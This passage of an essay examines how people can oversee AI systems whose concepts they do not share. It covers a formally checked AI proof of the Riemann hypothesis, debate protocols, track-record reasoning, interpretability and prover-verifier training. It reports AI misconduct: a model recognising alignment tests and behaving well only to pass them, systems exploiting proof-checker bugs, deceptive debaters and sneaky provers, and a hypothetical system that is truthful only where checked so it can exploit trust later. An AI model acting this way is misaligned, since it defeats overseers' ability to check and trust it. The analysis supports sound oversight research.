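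share of the gap closed = (result with the new word − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

Across seven concepts the average was 92%. The worst word, for long answers, managed only 36%.

Gemma was never given a definition of these words, but it could often produce one. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such a description might be made up, so the researchers used a test they call plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word in the request with the description and measures whether the same behaviour follows. For each concept, they also asked Gemma a dozen questions and had a stronger model, Gemini, condense the replies into one description. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

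Some of the synonyms were words no person would use that way, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms. In an informal trial, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer similarly made its responses more flattering.

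Some of Gemma's synonyms may partly reflect where training started rather than what the new word came to mean. The researchers started each new word's list of numbers as a copy of an ordinary word's. The word for flattery started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". A word that made Gemma overuse "like" also started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for that word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like".

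Plug-in evaluation is a useful check against invented descriptions, but it measures a description's effect on a model. "Lack" passes the test fairly well, yet an overseer would learn nothing about short answers from it. Even a sensible description may partly reflect the stronger model that condensed it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes drew on how Gemma behaved in its replies, such as its repeated use of "like", as well as on what Gemma said about the word.

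Most of the concepts in this experiment were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. One was closer to a machine concept. It covered answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property people can't easily recognise in a text. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word for the concept, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. A word can therefore transfer a concept from one model to another without any person understanding it.

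### Concepts chosen because they could be taught

None of these studies measures what share of machine concepts people can learn, because each began with concepts that were likely to be teachable. The chess study selected such concepts deliberately. The step that matched each concept with a student network eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

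The filter does not show that the other 98% were alien to people. Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or peculiarities of a single position, and the published figures do not separate these from concepts that were useful but hard to teach. The filter also tested teaching on a network, which may be a poor guide to people. An early version of AlphaZero might quickly learn something that no grandmaster could, or struggle with something that a grandmaster would see at once.

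The grandmasters' lack of improvement on five concepts is also weak evidence that they failed to learn them. With only four puzzles in each test, a player can easily learn a concept without scoring higher. Suppose teaching doubled a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 50%, roughly the overall change in the study. The second score would still be no higher than the first about a third of the time. Over thirteen concepts, players would fail to improve on four or five even if they had learned them all.

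In the other studies, the selection was less formal. Go professionals chose what to study, and improved mainly in the opening, where similar positions recur. Hewitt and colleagues picked concepts they could define well enough to generate examples. In science, a team may have little to publish unless it finds a recognisable cue in a network's features.

A better estimate would require a random sample of the concepts that a system demonstrably uses, drawn before anyone checks whether they can be taught. Some players would study examples of these concepts while others studied random positions, and researchers would need many more than four puzzles per concept. World champions have little time for this, so researchers would probably have to recruit weaker players, who might fail to learn concepts that a champion could. The sample would also include only concepts the extraction method can find.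 The chess method looks for a single direction in the network's internal numbers, so it could miss a concept stored in a more complicated form.

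## Checking a result without understanding it

An overseer who cannot learn a system's concepts may still be able to check whether its answer is right. Mathematicians have the strictest way of doing this, and in November 2026 they used it on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. They established within about a day that the proof was correct, although nobody could explain all of it, including the mathematician who released it.

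The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. They understand well why the extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and thousands of published results assume that Riemann was right.

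Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. He published a four-page note but no paper. The proof is an archive of 175,187 files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines. (The note also gave a page count for a version in prose, but Alpöge later admitted that the figure was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

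### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, a person or a computer has checked that every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by a basic rule of logic. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are usually far too many.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program, the kernel, checks that every function in the expression receives an argument of the right type. The check does not depend on what A and B are about or how anyone thought of the proof.

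Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, starts with whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem people care about. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some altered version, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

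Compiling the archive mostly required a big enough computer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. He also listed the axioms behind the main theorems. This matters because Lean allows a file to declare new axioms, so a cheat could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty, and the third allows it to treat equivalent objects as the same.

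Bugs in proof checkers became a more serious worry during 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that AI models had become very good at finding them, including in Lean's kernel. Some people feared that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner had not seen a system do this without being told to, but thought that checkers should come with proofs of their own correctness, and wrote con-leche, a checker that has one. Its proof shows that if ordinary set theory is sound, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

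Con-leche accepted the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Both worked from a plain file listing the steps of the proof, so malicious code in the archive could not interfere. No checker found a wrong step, but older versions of two checkers could not check the proof because it used a type of definition they did not support. Some of the slowest runs were still running on 22 November.

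Finally, volunteers wrote a short file that stated the theorems, left the proofs blank and imported only Mathlib. Two programs compared this file with what the archive had proved. They would have caught a proof that redefined the zeta function to make the theorems easier to prove.

### The twenty lines that people had to read

None of these programs can tell whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statements, or twenty-four with the axioms, and takes them apart clause by clause. The main one is Mathlib's:

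if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Without the second condition the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. Loeffler's first version left out the third condition, s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The definition described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) therefore makes ζ(1) about −0.977. If this accidental value had been 0, the statement without the third condition would have been false, and so unprovable, only because of Lean's conventions.

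Mistakes that make a statement false are fairly safe, because the proof will fail. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all the numbers to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

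The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for readers, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had checked it carefully. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean would currently take more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. How much people must read therefore depends on how much of the subject they have already formalized themselves, and it could grow quickly if AI systems start proving theorems about objects they invented.

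A person who reads the proof can easily misjudge it. Nielsen, a critic of the archive, followed the argument down from the main theorem and found that a condition with a geometric name was defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive in 52 hours and traced all 1,478,219 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Nielsen was right that these include the condition defined as "True" and not the meaningful version.

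A valid proof can establish a fact, such as 2 = 2, and never use it, so a proof can mention a condition without depending on it. Schiller found that the proof creates a certificate that the geometric condition holds and passes it along, but detected no step that uses the certificate's contents. Schiller does not claim that the condition could be deleted, and does not claim to understand the mathematics. Anyone who hopes to learn from a machine-written proof could be misled by its names, which may describe ideas that the proof does not use.

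### Learning the proof in layers

Alpöge's release also became a test of layered understanding. Mathematicians had a proof they knew was right, and many badly wanted to know how it worked.

They began with maps. The treemap shows every file as a rectangle and labels it with a likely field of mathematics, but the label matches a language model's classification only about half the time. A more useful map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the code. It presents one hard estimate about prime numbers, followed by two steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. Someone with a little university mathematics can start from the end and follow the outline of those two steps.

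The last step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. If ρ is one of the zeros that the hypothesis is about, then so is 1 − ρ. If one of these zeros lies to the left of the line with real part ½, another lies to the right, so it is enough to show that none lie to the right.

The step before it connects the zeros to the primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The map uses the quantity

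G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over all n up to y, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sum adds up the prime powers with certain weights, and the other terms subtract its expected growth. Apart from a constant and some tiny corrections, what remains is a sum of waves, one for each zero. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like y to the power β. If every β is ½, G(y) never strays much more than 0.046√y from the constant. A single zero with β = 0.6 would eventually push it far beyond that.

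A good enough ceiling on the primes' fluctuations thus rules out zeros to the right of the line. The proof establishes such a ceiling for certain combinations of sums like G, on long stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. There the combination never exceeds

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as anyone likes. Lean has checked separately that the theorem follows if this estimate holds, so a reader can take the estimate on trust and study everything after it.

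People get stuck on the estimate itself. Maier traces the argument to a method by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Showing that this works takes material from across modern number theory.

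Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems. A 164-page first draft appeared on 21 November, and a 265-page second draft appeared a day later (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory and works through the simplest case in full. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code.

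This is roughly what layered understanding should look like after two days. A reader can learn everything above the thirteen hypotheses and knows what to study next, but no checker has certified the guide. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. A guide to the Riemann proof could also fail to match the Lean proof. Its readers would still be right to believe the theorem, but they might misunderstand why it is true.

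The archive's length was the other obstacle. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting everything the final theorems never used, but this removed at most about 8%, and they never got the reduced version to compile (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). They learned that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

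On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it. (The wording of the theorems is identical, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland has not formally checked that the definitions underneath are equivalent.)

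More than 99% of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, so the length was not a sign of reasoning far beyond people. Alpöge had expected something like this. Letovsky (2026), writing about OpenAI's proofs in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an AI system may make a proof longer and harder to follow just by failing to define a recurring pattern. Defining the pattern shortens the proof and usually makes it clearer. But a shorter proof is not always clearer. Sernau's team also made an edition for human readers, with more structure and a lot of documentation, and its code is about 300,000 lines long, four times as long as the compact edition's.

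When Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody could explain the whole proof, and five days later Landymore still described it as almost unreadable. By early December, people understood the statement, the symmetry argument and the link between zeros and primes well. They also had an outline of the estimate and a list of what remained to be explained. The volunteers' one attempt to simplify the proof without Anthropic failed, so most of the progress has relied on help from AI systems.

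The case is also weaker evidence about alien concepts than its fame suggests, because theta lifts and the proof's other main tools are human inventions that specialists have studied for decades. Claude combined them in a way nobody had thought of. The chain of √x lifts may turn out to be a new concept, but Alpöge could describe it to other number theorists in a sentence. A proof built on objects with no human definition would be a harder test.

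### Whether a proof that nobody has read is worth having

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that Alpöge's Lean archive meets none of these requirements. They reason that a proof normally frees mathematicians from having to trust one another, because anyone with enough skill can work through it alone, but that a reader of the archive cannot do this. Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and would not say he knows them to be true until he had studied them himself.

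The mathematician Bill Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis (2026) quotes this in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay from seven months before the Riemann proof, and gives an example from his own work. His second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Later mathematicians built on those definitions, which Bessis considers the real innovation. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis was valuable largely because mathematicians would have to invent new ideas to prove it, and they have not yet extracted those ideas from the archive.

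Other mathematicians put reliability first. Hales, who cares most about the reliability of mathematics "in support of science and civilization", has good reason to welcome a theorem that so many programs have checked. It is also useful immediately. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about divisors. If σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, then for every n above 5,040

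σ(n) < e^γ × n × log log n

For 10,080, which has unusually many divisors, the two sides are 39,312 and about 39,900. Within two days of the release, volunteers had combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean proof of the equivalence, which gave them a proof of Robin's inequality for every such n. They did not need to know what a theta lift is, and neither does anyone who combines Alpöge's proof with one of the many published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis.

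Proofs that people can read are also less reliable than the objection implies. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and about eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems that AI models helped them find. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which included Lean code, contained a sign error that led to their retraction. Mathematicians also relied for years on the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although hardly anyone could have checked all of it alone.

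Friedman is right that most people who believe the Riemann proof are trusting others. But dozens of people have rebuilt the archive using checkers written by different programmers, and anyone with a large computer can do the same, which is much better than trusting one expert's word. The demand for insight seems too strong for somebody who wants to use the theorem now. It makes more sense as a demand for future work, and on that the two sides are close. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranks recent AI-assisted results by how well people have digested them and puts this one at the undigested end, and that Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

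### Debate, for questions that no program can check

The method works because people could write down in twenty lines what would count as success. Nobody can do this for whether a new law will reduce poverty or whether a research plan is sound. For such questions, an overseer has to judge the system's reasons, which may be far too long or too difficult for her to follow.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system as a critic. Two systems defend different answers, a person who knows less than they do judges which argued better, and training rewards the winner. The authors hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a debater supports a claim by splitting it into two smaller ones, then splits each of those in turn, through twenty levels. The argument then contains about a million basic claims, but the judge doesn't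 have to check them all. Any false claim must have at least one false part, provided that its two parts together imply it. The opponent points to the false part, the debate moves there, and after twenty such choices the judge has one basic claim to check.

Debate would let the judge check much harder claims. For example, to prove that White can force a win in a board game, a single adviser might have to list a reply to every possible defence. In a debate, the opponent plays the best defence it can find, and the judge follows only that line. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can verify answers to problems in the class NP with one adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can verify answers to problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. But the judge must still be able to evaluate the final position, which a weak chess player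 could not do in a case like AlphaZero's Qc1.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had a simple network, acting as the judge, identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing them, each in support of a different answer.

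The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the false part. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this. The obfuscated arguments problem, as they called it, had come up in trials where people debated physics questions. The dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. Since the conclusion is false, there must be a mistake somewhere, but neither debater knows where.

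In a debate about factoring, for example, a dishonest debater can win with a false claim. Take a number N with about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, and therefore that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. The debater splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half in the same way, and after about a thousand guesses a single number is left. The judge finds that this number does not divide N and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

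If judges accepted an honest debater's protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could raise the same protest against any long and correct argument. In this example, the honest debater could instead teach the judge the quick test. But a debater that knows the answer through something like Ramanujan's intuition may have no such argument, and a system with concepts that people lack could often be in this position.

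Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replied with different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each part and does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the factoring example, the estimator can insist that a divisor exists while giving each half of the range an even chance of containing it. The prover does not know where the divisor is either, so it cannot reliably show that these probabilities are wrong.

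They proved that under these rules an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The main condition is that true claims must have stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning usually fail this condition. If an argument has a thousand steps and the estimator gives each an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance, and the prover cannot gain much by contesting any one step. Alpöge's proof depends on more than a million definitions and theorems, and one mistake could ruin it, so debate would not work for checking it, but a proof checker is well suited to the task.

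Nobody knows how many important questions outside mathematics have stable arguments. Many probably do, since a scientist or a trial judge usually relies on several independent pieces of evidence and can lose one without changing her mind. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters and a judge who gets the simple claims right. It would not help an overseer who is confidently wrong about those claims, or who cannot understand them because she lacks a concept they involve.

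AI systems already seem to be improving fastest on tasks with verifiable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on these tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a proof checker can grade millions of attempts during training, whereas open-ended work needs human graders, who are slow and sometimes easy to impress. If this continues, a developer could have a system that proves theorems no person can follow but gives mediocre advice on policy. The gap is also difficult to measure, because people can't tell whether a system's policy advice has improved unless they can recognise good advice.

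## What human overseers can and cannot check

Overseers have to make decisions about AI outputs ranging from proofs to policy advice. If they don't share a system's concepts, what they can check depends largely on how soon a mistake would show and whether it would show somewhere they are looking.

### A proof, a drug and a plan

Formal proofs are the easiest case to check. Once people agree that the statement means what they intended, a proof checker can establish that it is true, as several checkers did for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. An overseer can follow every step of the proof and still not understand the concepts behind it. She also learns nothing about the system's aims, which don't affect whether the proof is valid but could affect what the system leaves out. If she asks it to look for weaknesses in an encryption method, it might prove a minor result and withhold a serious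 one.

A new drug is harder to check, but researchers can test it without knowing why it works. They can give it to half of a group of patients, chosen at random, and compare them with the other half. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although scientists don't fully understand its mechanism. Carter points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, starting with herbal medicine. A drug that came straight from an AI system would have no such history.

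Researchers can learn from a trial whether the drug helps, but they will probably miss harms that are rare or slow. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take the drug, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have it. When none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about

3/n

which is one in a thousand here. They also have to think of measuring the right thing. Refrigerators with CFC coolants worked well from the 1930s, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that these coolants could destroy the ozone layer. The system's aims matter more for a drug than for a proof, since a system that meant harm could choose one that the trial would miss.

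A long-term plan is the hardest of the three to check. Suppose a system proposes a thirty-year economic plan for a country, and the worst effects of a bad plan would appear only after twenty years, when nobody could undo them. The overseer can check the arithmetic and the cited facts, and compare the first year's results with the forecast. Debate may help if the argument for the plan rests on several independent supports. But she can follow that argument only as far as she understands its concepts, and good early results are weak evidence because a plan meant to do harm later would probably also start well. Whether she should accept the plan therefore depends heavily on the system's aims, which she is least able to check.

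### Why a good record is not enough

An overseer might trust an AI system because it has been right before. Paul Christiano discussed when this is reasonable, in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a researcher who doubted that overseers would have the resources to reverse-engineer complicated systems. Christiano thinks a careful reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If a system produces hunches like Ramanujan's, and mathematicians keep proving them, the overseer can infer that its hunches are generally true. She can then rely on a new one she cannot check.

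This inference has a weak point. Let T be the hypothesis that the system gives true answers everywhere, and C the hypothesis that it gives true answers only where she can check. Both predict a perfect record on the questions she checks, so by Bayes' rule

P(T | record) / P(C | record) = P(T) / P(C)

and the record leaves their relative probability where it started.

Suppose she starts by giving a 50% probability to the system being merely unreliable, with nine in ten of its answers correct, 45% to T, and 5% to C. After 100 correct answers in a row, she can practically rule out the unreliable system. The probability of T is now 90%, and the probability of C, the hypothesis she fears, has doubled to 10%. Another million correct answers would leave it at 10%.

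Wei Dai worried that the probability of a type C system could end up close to 50%, and thought it would have to be negligible if people relied on such judgements repeatedly. Even 10% is high, because if an overseer depended on ten such systems in turn, and the risks were independent, the chance that all ten were truthful everywhere would be about 35%. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and replied that a type C system is probably not catastrophic unless it is actively trying to make things go wrong. A system that guesses carelessly when nobody can check will give some bad advice, but the dangerous kind tells the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later.

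Random checks help to some extent. If an AI system can't tell which answers an overseer will check, it has to answer truthfully whenever the overseer could check. That leaves the questions nobody can check in time, which include the main questions about a long-term plan.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a more capable system would work against human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

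### How much she needs to know about the inside

The overseer needs evidence from inside the system to tell T from C. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but it is obviously unreliable.

Even an imperfect internal test could help her more than a million correct answers. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of systems of type C and for 5% of truthful ones. If it stays silent, the probability of C falls from 10% to

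(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The 80% figure is hard to confirm. Researchers can measure it on systems they have deliberately given a deceptive tendency, but a system that became deceptive without their help might be quite different.

Wei Dai asked whether an overseer has to understand everything a model does, or only enough to be sure it is not doing something malign. Christiano answered that she needs to understand what facts the model "knows", but not everything it does. In his simple example, linear regression, a computer can fit a formula that predicts house prices from floor area and age with far less work than a person would need to choose the numbers by hand. Yet the finished formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, so an overseer may not have to retrace how a system was built. But a network with alien concepts may contain knowledge that she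 cannot state. Christiano conceded that his standard was still fuzzy.

Detecting a single property can take much less. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes a striking case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic compared the network's internal numbers on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v that stood for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted some multiple α of it while the model worked:

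z′ = z − αv

where z is a list of the network's internal numbers. With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, even though they understood very little about what was happening in the model. The 8% is only a rough guide. The method only partially suppressed the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher. Altering a network may also cause misbehaviour as a side effect, and Nanda's team considers ruling this out a core difficulty.

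Deception is probably harder to detect than a model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers need examples of deception to build a detector, and they staged most of the ones they have. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", in which case it would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some of them with interpretability tools. That skill is useful, but people had already thought of the flaw. A system might mislead its overseer through a representation that looks nothing like a human intention to deceive, and nobody would know which pair of prompts to compare to find it.

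Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it concerns what a model optimizes for. Their argument is a reason to examine a model's internals, but it does not establish how much an overseer has to find there before she can trust a plan.

### Accepting only what people can understand

A cautious overseer could reject any output that people cannot understand within a set limit, such as a month of expert work or a fixed multiple of the computation that produced it. This rule protects her from plans whose reasoning she cannot follow, but not from a system that gives her a clear argument while acting for other reasons.

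The budget also makes her reject good results. With a limit of one day, mathematicians would have rejected Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and doctors who insisted on knowing a drug's mechanism would still refuse to prescribe metformin. The budget therefore makes little sense where people can check a result independently, but more sense for long-term plans, which they can't check that way. Using it there means giving up the difference between the best plan the system can find and the best one people can understand, and nobody knows how large that difference is.

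People could lose a great deal if AI systems were limited to what people can understand. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes imaginary humans who serve ants and obey them perfectly. In one version, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus attacks the colonies, the humans identify it and lead infected ants away. They may not develop an antifungal, because that is too far beyond ants' understanding, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease to them.

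Relaxing the budget creates a different problem, because the overseer then has to rely on instructions. Conitzer's ants give the humans a sense of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. The humans respond by farming anteaters, releasing them beside the colonies and spearing them, and some ants get eaten in the process. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. A superintelligent system would likewise have options that people have never dreamed of and that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. A list of forbidden harms covers only the harms that somebody can describe. (An algorithm that held the explanation for people would run into the same trouble, because someone would still have to define a catastrophe.)

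Telling the system to do what people would want if they understood is not enough either. In the last of Conitzer's stories, a council of humans tries to work out whether ants would like to travel close to the speed of light. The question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

Conitzer assumes that the system is as far above people as people are above ants. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because ants, unlike people, have no writing or mathematics to extend their thinking. Conitzer doubts that people could eventually understand everything important, partly because they still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But physicists can work without that intuition, and an overseer often could too. Even if the gap is much smaller, instructions can fail to rule out harms that nobody knows about yet.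 An engineer in 1930 ordered to avoid every known hazard could still have chosen a coolant that destroys ozone.

### Training systems to give answers people can check

An overseer who cannot follow a system's answers could ask developers to train it to write answers that are easier to check, instead of rejecting them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with language models that solved grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

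OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) summarizes a study in which researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. The researchers showed solutions from different stages of training to people who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. The judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly optimized model as on those from less optimized versions.

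The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data and began another round. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed longer and longer to find a convincing mistake, while people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

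By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's. But the prover's accuracy had improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracies at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

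It may be possible to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form a verifier could check. The solver alone got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model that they trained with a method like Kirchner's got 22.3%. They acknowledge that it may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the result is evidence only about whether a small model can check them.

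Using a small model in place of a person is risky when the system being checked is far more capable than either. In Kirchner's experiment, training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Poor settings may have caused this, but the researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover. If so, the method could fail for the systems that people most need help checking.

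The method also requires problems with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for thirty-year plans. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that clear writing learned on checkable problems might carry over to others, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this. An overseer would also learn little about the system's aims. She can verify an answer from a legible solution without knowing how the model reached it, and a translator may justify an answer on quite different grounds from the solver's. Training a sneaky prover also has a drawback, since people in a pilot study with some design flaws caught fewer of its mistakes as the rounds went on.

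### Full understanding or one signal among several

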